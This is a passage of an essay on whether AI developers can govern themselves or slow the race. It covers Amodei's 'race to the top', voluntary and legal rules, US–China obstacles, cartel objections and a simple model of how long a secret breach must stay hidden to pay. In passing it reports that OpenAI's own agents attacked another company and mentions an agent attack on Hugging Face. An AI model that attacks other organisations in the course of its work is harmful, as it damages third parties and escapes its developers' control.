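Amodei described how good practice might spread without a regulator, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This depends on the companies being few, competing for the same people and watching one another closely, which are conditions Ostrom would recognise. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is the best example so far.

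There is also some evidence that voluntary norms can spread among governments. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found growing agreement on aims such as accountability and data protection, though the methods differed. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were voluntary in 2019 and had become a baseline for the G20 by 2024. But a government gives up much less by agreeing on aims for how people use AI than by slowing its leading companies.

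Mowshowitz replies to Amodei that a company must stay near the front to lead a race to the top, so it pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safeguards. If even the best safeguards are still inadequate, this is a bad trade. Amodei accepts there is a tension, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. His evidence about recruits also comes only from his own account, and letting evaluators in is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

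### The case for putting the law behind it

Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". InfoCom reports his reason as being that a single company breaking its commitments could put the public at risk. If five developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise through the year, the chance that all five kept it would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

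He also sees voluntary action as a stopgap until a law passes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should meanwhile set standards together, with evaluators to verify them. Karpf also supports regulation but does not want Amodei to shape it, because the head of the leading company has an obvious interest in where the limits are set.

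The main objection is that the United States may not enact a law. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled but that the Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January. Wiblin expected them to hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With those numbers, an override would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted for it.

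Wiblin still thought narrower measures could pass, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights or report incidents to Congress. Some might win 70 or more votes in the Senate, and Congress could attach others to must-pass bills. He cited polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Public support does not guarantee a law, however, and delay carries its own risk. Wallsten summarises work by Steven Callander in which an industry gains political power while policymakers are still learning about it, so a government that waits to understand AI may lose the ability to regulate it.

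Any government would also need people able to check what the companies told it. Chatham House noted that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the largest private developers spend in a week. Evaluators embedded in the companies could do some of this checking, as West Basin's watermaster did for the court, but only if the government rather than the company could choose them and guarantee their access.

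### The case that it will fail

Chatham House was the most pessimistic about agreement between states. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no reason to let a treaty restrain them. China can't accept inspections that would let outsiders see its models' weights and how it trains them. Chatham House therefore thought that serious international rules might come only after a crisis, when failing to act had clearly become worse than cooperating.

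In the race model described earlier, firms face a similar problem, since a close rival can push even a cautious leader into taking risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who think slowing the race is not enough, have proposed a permanent ban on AI systems too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the prize, but a national ban would not bind China, and an international one would need the inspections that Chatham House thinks China would refuse.

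Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to be careful. He wants it to keep that lead by blocking sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. This might give American companies room to slow down, but it also makes his third step harder, because he is asking China to cooperate on safety while his own government tries to hold it back. Alberto reported that Beijing called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook".

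Events in the summer of 2026 partly support the prediction about crises. The employees' letter, Amodei's essay and the accord all followed the attack on Hugging Face within three months. But the attack did little lasting damage, so the response may also show that companies can act on a warning before a disaster. Governments moved more cautiously, and the agreement between Washington and Beijing covers only incidents.

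### The case against trying

Some critics think a successful slowdown would be worse than a failed one. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers that a start-up may not be able to. A slowdown would also protect the leaders from open models, which could become their most serious competitors. Trump objects that "whoever wins AI wins", so any pause risks giving the victory to China.

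AI firms that agree on limits could be accused of forming a cartel, since Ostrom's principles can help companies fix prices as well as help fishers manage a shared fishery. The rules offer some protection against this. California applies its main duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so smaller companies are exempt from them. A limit that ends when a model passes a published safety test is also harder to use to protect profits than a general agreement to go slowly. But somebody has to write the test, and the leading companies will probably know more about it than anyone else involved.

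A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father died of an illness that doctors can now cure. If his forecast is right, a year's delay could lead to many deaths. He still thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would be worthwhile, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real systems. Nobody has reliable estimates of the harm or the benefit of such a delay.

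### How long a breach can stay hidden

Supporters of self-governance rely on repeated contact, while sceptics expect hidden breaches and a race that ends too soon for punishment to matter. In an invented example, two developers each earn 10 a month while both hold back. If one secretly races, it earns 15 a month until the other finds out. After that, both race and earn 4 each. Each month, the contest ends for good with probability *h*, and the payments stop.

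A cheat gains 5 a month for the *k* months in which nobody notices, and afterwards loses 6 a month. Cheating pays when

5[1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ] > 6(1 − *h*)ᵏ,

which means that (1 − *h*)ᵏ must be below 5/11. If the contest has a 2 per cent chance of ending each month, a developer would have to hide its breach for 40 months to profit from it. If the chance is 10 per cent, 8 months are enough, and at 20 per cent only 4. A large prize for whoever is ahead at the end would shorten these times further.

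Evaluators who work inside an AI company every day could plausibly discover a forbidden training run within weeks. That favours self-governance among American companies, provided they all admit evaluators and let them publish their findings. No comparable inspectors exist between the United States and China, and the International Whaling Commission took eighteen years to get observers onto ships.

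The evidence on how much a lead is worth is mixed. Anthropic gave up its pledge in February because of competition, then delayed a training run in the autumn when, by Karpf's account, it was ahead. OpenAI paused training after its own agents attacked another company. Each company acted alone, Anthropic from a strong position and OpenAI after a scare, so nobody yet knows whether a developer that was slightly behind would wait because it had agreed to.

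The example also assumes that a breach costs only money. If secret racing could cause a disaster before anyone noticed, punishment would come too late, and even a short delay in discovery would be dangerous. People could learn from the July attack, but Amodei fears they would not have that chance with a more capable group of agents that had the same faults.
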